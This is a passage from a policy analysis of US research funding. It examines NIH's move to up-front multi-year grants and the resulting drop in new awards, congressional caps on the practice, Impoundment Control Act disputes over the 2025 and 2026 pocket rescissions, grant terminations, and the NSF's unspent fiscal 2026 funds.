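New awards recover by the fifth year, but the number of projects under way doesn't return to 100 until the ninth. The agency makes 40 fewer grants during the switch than it otherwise would. To avoid losing any, it would need an extra $200 million, or two years' budget, spread over the first four years. That money would cover the future years of grants already under way, so the agency couldn't recover it while the policy lasted.

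Switching only half of the money for new grants causes a smaller drop in their number. In the first year, $10 million pays for ten grants in the old way and another $10 million pays for two in full, for a total of 12 new grants instead of 20.

### Award numbers in 2025 and 2026

NIH made most of its up-front awards for fiscal 2025, which pay for several years of research at once, in the last three months of the fiscal year. Delays and terminated grants had left its spending far behind, and most of its money expires on 30 September. Up-front awards let it commit large sums quickly, according to *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) from the Association of American Medical Colleges, which represents institutions that receive much of this money.

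AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) compared the two years after the change with fiscal 2024. "Competing" grants are new awards plus renewals that must compete again for funding.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants | 64,000 | 58,500 | 56,600 |
| Competing grants | 16,000 | 13,000 | 15,680 |
| Up-front money for competing research project grants | $964 million | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
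| Up-front share of competing research project grants | 10% | 25% | 22% |

NIH made fewer new grants in 2025 even though it spent more on awards than its average for the previous three years. The Congressional Research Service (2026) concluded that the up-front policy had probably contributed to the drop. Based on Berg's figures, NIH committed about $1 billion more to the later years of grants in 2025 than in 2024. If a typical new grant costs $600,000 a year, that money could have started roughly 1,700 more grants, which by this rough estimate is a little over half of the shortfall.

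The grants affected by the loss included the R01, NIH's standard grant for an individual scientist's project. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reports that the number of researchers winning an R01 fell from 7,720 to 5,885. The funding rate for researchers within ten years of their degree dropped from 26% to 19%, partly because more of them applied. The rate for established researchers fell about as much, from 27% to 20%.

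Neuroscience suffered more than most fields. The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* attributed most of the decline to the up-front funding policy, but BRAIN's shrinking budget probably added to it. Joshua Jacobs, a biomedical engineer at Columbia University, thought his proposal's score would surely have won funding in earlier years. He told the site that he did not know whether to close his existing projects or write more applications.

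Competing awards then recovered in 2026 to within 2% of the 2024 level, although NIH spent almost as much on up-front grants as in 2025. The recovery is consistent with how up-front funding works, since the grants NIH had paid in full in 2025 required no money from the 2026 budget. Berg had estimated that this would free enough money for about 600 more awards. NIH also used up-front funding in 2026 mostly for small two-year exploratory grants, which cost less to fund up front.

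The total number of grants continued to fall, but the drop overstates the damage. A grant paid in yearly instalments is counted every year, while one paid up front is counted only once. NIH made about 1,000 more up-front awards in 2025 than in 2024, and their absence from the 2026 count could explain perhaps half of that year's decline.

Annual totals also don't show how long researchers had to wait. By the end of March 2026, NIH had made 54% fewer competing awards than at the same point in 2024, partly because of a government shutdown the previous autumn. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, told the House Appropriations Committee it would catch up, and advised scientists, "don't pay attention to the hype". NIH did spend its whole grants budget by September, but by then universities had already decided on hiring and doctoral admissions for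 the year.

### Congress sets a limit

Two senators, Republican Shelley Moore Capito and Democrat Tammy Baldwin, tried to limit up-front funding in fiscal 2026 to its 2024 level. In February 2026, Congress passed a final law that set the limit at the 2025 level instead, apparently because the White House budget office insisted, according to Berg. This stopped the policy from growing but kept the increase that had already happened. The limit applies to money that NIH commits for more than one year of an award, according to AAMC's *NIH Forward Funding*.

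Congress could also have given NIH enough money to make the change without losing awards. Berg estimated that this would take a 4% increase in the agency's budget, or 6.7% after allowing for inflation. According to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), the same law raised the base budget by $415 million, which is less than 1%.

The administration asked to pay for all competing research project grants up front in fiscal 2027. This would resemble the complete switch in the example, but would be less severe because NIH already pays for some grants this way. Before Congress imposed the 2026 limit, the National Cancer Institute had estimated that even the partial switch would reduce the share of applications it funded for two common types of grant from 9% to 4%.

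The House Appropriations Committee approved its 2027 HHS spending bill by 34 votes to 28 on 9 June, O'Toole and Prest reported in *AAMC, NIH Coalition Issue Statements on House FY27 HHS Spending Bill*. The vote followed party lines, but the committee had adopted a bipartisan amendment that again limits multi-year awards to the 2025 amount, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. The advocacy group ACT for NIH welcomed the limit because it would give patients "as many shots on goal as possible".

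The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* directs agencies to state in their 2028 budget requests how much it will cost to continue the grants they have already made. Appropriators could then see how much of a proposed budget is available for new work. The House and Senate still have to agree on a final bill.

### Secure grants and secure programmes

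Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the health department, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that up-front funding would help researchers, especially young ones, by giving them more stable funding and early money to equip a laboratory. Berg replies that the old system was already stable, because NIH approved 98–99% of the yearly continuations. At that rate, a five-year grant has a 92–96% chance of getting through its four continuations, so paying it in full at the start raises the chance of complete funding by at most eight percentage points.

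Suppose 100 people apply to the agency in the example every year. Under yearly instalments, each has about a 19% chance of winning a grant and keeping it for five years. In the first year of a complete switch to paying grants in full upfront, the chance falls to 4%, and it doesn't pass the old figure until the fifth year, when it reaches 20%. People who apply after that have slightly better odds than under instalments, but a young scientist whose post ends in two years can't wait that long.

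Some evidence suggests that NIH can shield young researchers from this. In October 2026, NIH announced a record number of grants for early-career investigators (NIH 2026). However, their success rate could still be low if applications are rising too.

The 98–99% figure also comes from a period when the government rarely ended grants early. After the terminations of 2025, researchers have more reason to want all five years' money committed at once. Up-front funding protects a grant if Congress cuts the next budget, but it gives less protection against officials who want to end the grant, because the money stays in the Treasury until the university spends it.

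For the programme as a whole, up-front funding can make cuts easier. The administration proposed cutting NIH by about 40% for fiscal 2026. If the agency in the example took a 40% cut under yearly instalments, it would have $60 million left. It would have to abandon 20 of the 80 grants it had promised to continue and start no new ones, and the researchers and their universities would complain to Congress. If it had paid for every older grant in advance, the same cut would reduce new grants from 20 to 12, and no current grant holder would lose funding.

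Berg suspects that this was part of the plan. He points out that the administration proposed the change together with the 40% cut, and that its budget director, Russell Vought, helped to write Project 2025, a conservative programme for government. Project 2025 suggested that Congress consider handing NIH's grants budget to the states, which would be simpler if NIH had few existing commitments. Berg is inferring motives, and he accepts that the official argument about flexibility has some truth. Whatever the motive, unpaid instalments restrict what an agency can do with its budget, and they give many people a reason to defend next year's appropriation.

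A new grant scheme for AI security research would have no old grants to pay for, so it could fund grants up front without the costly switch. With $10 million a year, it could start two five-year grants of $5 million each every year from the beginning. If it paid in yearly instalments instead, its manager might be tempted to start ten grants at once, leaving no money for new projects until the sixth year. But five years is a long time to commit to one method in AI. With two-year grants at $1 million a year, similar in length to NIH's exploratory awards, the scheme could pay for five new projects in full every year.

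## When the executive does not spend what the legislature voted

Researchers can lose money even after Congress has appropriated it. Congress refused to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by more than half for fiscal 2026, but the agency ended that year with at least $1 billion unspent. The executive impounds money when it delays or refuses to spend what Congress appropriated. A 1974 law restricts impoundment, but the Trump administration and Congress's auditors disagree about what it allows.

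### Nixon and the Impoundment Control Act

Earlier presidents had occasionally held money back, but Richard Nixon did it on a much larger scale. In 1972 Congress overrode his veto of a clean water law that provided up to $11 billion over two years for sewage works. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency to release only $5 billion. New York City sued, and in *Train v. City of New York* (1975) the Supreme Court held that the law required the agency to release the full amount.

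States, organisations and individuals brought more than 60 lawsuits over Nixon's impoundments, according to Justice Elena Kagan's dissent in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). She writes that courts consistently rejected the claim that the Constitution gives presidents the power to impound funds. The courts therefore had to decide whether a particular law required the spending, and Nixon often lost on that question too.

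The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 distinguishes delays in spending, called deferrals, from cancellations. The President may defer spending to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or where another law allows it. He must notify Congress, and the delay can't run past the end of the fiscal year. He may not defer spending because he opposes the programme. The original Act did allow deferrals for policy reasons, but a federal appeals court ended that in 1987.

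To cancel money permanently, the President has to ask Congress for a rescission. He sends a "special message" listing the amounts, and agencies may withhold the money for 45 days, not counting long recesses, while Congress considers the request. A bill approving the request gets fast-track treatment and needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If Congress does not pass the bill in time, the agencies must make the money available again. Congress used this procedure in July 2025 to cancel about $9 billion, including the money for public broadcasting.

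GAO, Congress's auditor, reviews the President's messages and reports any impoundment he has not disclosed. It can also sue to force the release of money, but it must first notify Congress and wait 25 days. GAO first sued in 1975, over housing aid, and the case ended when the government released the funds. It had not sued again by 2025.

### The pocket rescission of August 2025

In a pocket rescission, the President asks Congress to cancel funding so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days Congress has to consider the request are over.

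Congress appropriated more than $30 billion for foreign aid in 2024, and some of it was due to expire on 30 September 2025. On 28 August 2025, President Trump proposed cancelling $4.9 billion of aid. Freking (2026), in *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*, called it the first pocket rescission in nearly 50 years. Agencies could withhold the money until at least 12 October, but it would expire on 30 September, so it could be lost without a vote in Congress.

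The White House argues that the 1974 Act allows pocket rescissions because it does not expressly prohibit them, according to Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026). GAO counters that the Act requires agencies to make the money available unless Congress passes a rescission bill. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, a legal opinion on a later pocket rescission, concludes that the Act permits only temporary withholding. GAO has the stronger argument. On the White House's reading, a president could send a message every August and cancel any expiring money that agencies had not yet committed, which would make Congress's 45 days to decide pointless.

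Aid organisations had already sued over the administration's wider freeze on foreign aid. On 3 September a district judge, Amir Ali, ordered the government to commit about $10.5 billion before the money expired. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court allows Trump to withhold $4B in foreign aid*, the government said it planned to spend $6.5 billion of that. It asked the Supreme Court to suspend the order for the remaining $4 billion.

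The Court agreed on 26 September, with three justices dissenting. The main issue was who may sue. The government argued that the Act leaves impoundment disputes to the President, Congress and GAO, so private groups cannot enforce an appropriation through the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agencies. The majority thought the government had made "a sufficient showing" on this point, and that the harm to the President's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh the harm to the aid groups. Solicitor General John Sauer had called Ali's order "a grave and urgent threat" to the President's ability to negotiate, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025).

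Kagan answered that, under the Act's first section, nothing in the Act affects the claims of any party to a lawsuit over impoundment. The government said that section covered only lawsuits already under way in 1974. Kagan replied that Congress wrote no such limit, and that the government itself had told an appeals court a month earlier that private groups could bring these cases. She considered having to spend money against the President's wishes "merely a frustration any President must bear".

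Because GAO must wait 25 days before it can sue, it is especially important whether anyone else can. If only GAO may sue, a president who sends his message in the last three weeks of September can be sure that the money will expire before a suit can be filed.

The majority called its order a "preliminary view" and did not rule on whether pocket rescissions are legal, but the $4 billion expired four days later.

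### A second attempt, this time at home

On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump sent a message covering about $810 million in 11 accounts. The House was in recess until after the November elections. Most of the money was for refugees and unaccompanied migrant children, and the administration said falling border crossings had made it unnecessary. Within four days, GAO called the withholding illegal. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan".

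Several groups sued, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026). A coalition of states argued that the cancellation broke the 1974 Act and the Constitution. An association of education grant recipients challenged the loss of $24.9 million for migrant students. The National Urban League (2026) and local housing groups sued over $56.1 million of the $57.5 million that Congress had provided for housing advice. They said the administration had cancelled the money to punish them for their past speech.

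The housing groups filed their case on 29 September, one day before the money was due to expire. Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline late the next day without deciding who was right (Hood-Nuño, 2026, *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). Her order kept the money available while the case continued, but it applied only to the housing grants.

By early December 2026 the Supreme Court had not decided whether a president may cancel money this way, or whether its doubts about private lawsuits apply to domestic programmes, where the President's authority over foreign affairs is not at stake. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* reports that the lower court in the foreign aid case found "no support in the text of the ICA" for the administration's reading. The think tank, a critic of the administration,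 said in October that no court had upheld a pocket rescission on the merits.

### Cancelling grants after signing them

Agencies can also end a grant after they have committed the money. In 2025 NIH and the NSF together terminated thousands of grants, many on subjects such as diversity and misinformation. They usually said that the work no longer matched their priorities. Federal grant rules allow termination for that reason if the terms of the award permit it.

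In August 2025, in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let NIH stop paying grants worth about $783 million while the litigation continued. The government argued that a grant resembles a contract, so a claim for the money belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages but generally can't order an agency to restart a project. The researchers replied that they were challenging an unlawful policy, which a district court can strike down. A different 5–4 majority left the lower court's ruling against the policy in place. Researchers can therefore win their challenge to the policy and still need a second lawsuit to recover the money.

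Terminating a grant does not always reduce total research spending, because the agency may be able to give the unspent money to another project. But once the original appropriation has expired, the agency generally can't use the money for new grants.

### The NSF's unspent money

In fiscal 2026 the NSF fell behind at the earlier stage of awarding grants. In March the Federation of American Scientists urged the government to release holds on research money. Agencies owe Congress spending plans that should reveal such delays, but in 2025 some departments sent plans with asterisks in place of amounts.

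By 17 September 2026 the NSF had made 6,200 awards, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. It had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion a year earlier (Quinn 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). Awards fell sharply in astronomy and materials science and less in physics, according to Zhang (2026) in *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*.

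Reports of the final shortfall differ. The New York Times put the money withheld at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of the NSF's main research budget, according to Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) put the unspent amount at $1 billion.

Some of the delay had an ordinary cause, the autumn 2025 shutdown. It forced the NSF to reschedule more than 300 proposal review meetings, according to the Federation of American Scientists newsletter *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026). Yet NIH also went through the shutdown and still spent its whole grants budget. NIH may have hurried because of its September deadline, while the NSF had another year to spend most of its research money. But the two agencies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

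The reason for the delay also matters legally. GAO does not count a delay as impoundment when an agency is trying to award the money but faces unavoidable obstacles. Holding the same money back because officials dislike the research would be an illegal deferral. An NSF spokesperson gave Quinn no explanation. *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reported in May that it was similarly unclear why the agency might be limiting grants to certain universities.

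The NSF also shifted money between fields. In *IMHO*, an analysis of the NSF's budget, Widder (2026) found that the main research account was about $7.2 billion in both 2024 and 2026. Within that account, the six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, and social science lost 40%. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. A newer directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46%.

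### Protections in the Senate's 2027 bills

The Senate's spending bills for fiscal 2027 respond to some of these problems. The Stand Up for Science Foundation lists the main provisions for the NSF. These provisions would differ from one another in legal force if the bills became law.

| Senate provision | Legal force if enacted |
|---|---|
| About $8.83 billion for the NSF | Binding as an appropriation, but sets no dates for awarding grants |
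| Overhead payments at rates negotiated for fiscal 2024 | Binding if the clause is in the act itself |
| More notices to Congress, including on spending plans | Agencies must report if the act requires it, but need not spend faster |
| Rejection of the plan to abolish the social science directorate | Committee instruction, not binding unless the act adopts it |
| Timely release of funding opportunities | Committee instruction, not binding unless the act adopts it |
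| Alarm at the dismissal of the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF | None |

The overhead clause would probably be the strongest new restriction. Universities negotiate rates with the government for overhead costs such as laboratory buildings and administrative work, and the administration has tried to cap these payments at 15%. The fiscal 2026 act blocked the cap at the NSF, NIST and other science agencies. The White House budget office has since proposed a wider rule on federal grants. The Senate bills would make it hard to use that rule to lower overhead rates, but they would not block the rule. According to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), the existing block on the cap depends on the continuing resolution, which expires on 11 December.

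Reports can still help. If the NSF had to report its awards every month, appropriators could see in April that it was a billion dollars behind, while it still had time to catch up. But they would then need a way to make the agency act. Committee instructions used to work largely because agencies wanted to stay on good terms with the people who set their budgets, and an administration that wants those budgets to shrink has less reason to comply.

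A separate bill from Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, would go further by requiring the White House budget office to release money at least 90 days before it expires, which for most annual funds means by 2 July. The budget office could then no longer withhold the money in September, though an agency could still be slow to award it. The bill would also need the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress could attach the same rule to a spending bill that the President wants, and add a clause letting grant recipients sue. That clause would settle the question that decided the 2025 order.

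### Why a longer deadline is only partial protection

Suppose the President sends a rescission message on 1 September 2027. One-year money for fiscal 2027 would expire after 29 days, before the 45-day period ended. If Congress had made the same money available for two years, agencies would have to release it in the autumn and would have most of another year to commit it. The President could try again in September 2028. No-year money doesn't expire, so a pocket rescission would not work on it.

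Congress can still cancel unspent money through an ordinary rescission, and a longer deadline for spending the money gives Congress more time to do so. A regular spending bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it is normally a compromise between the parties. But a fast-track rescission needs only a simple majority, so the majority party can later cancel the parts it disliked. Appropriators also have a reason to cancel old balances, because they can often use the savings to pay for something else within that year's spending limit.

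An administration can delay awards for a year, then point to the resulting balance as proof that the agency has more money than it needs. The NSF began fiscal 2027 with at least $1 billion left over, while House appropriators were proposing to cut its budget to $7 billion.

NIST's no-year money, including CAISI's, does not expire. But Congress could have cancelled the roughly $13 million of AI money that NIST left uncommitted in fiscal 2025, which was more than CAISI's whole annual appropriation. Signing contracts and grants sooner would have largely protected the money from rescission, but officials could still have terminated the awards.
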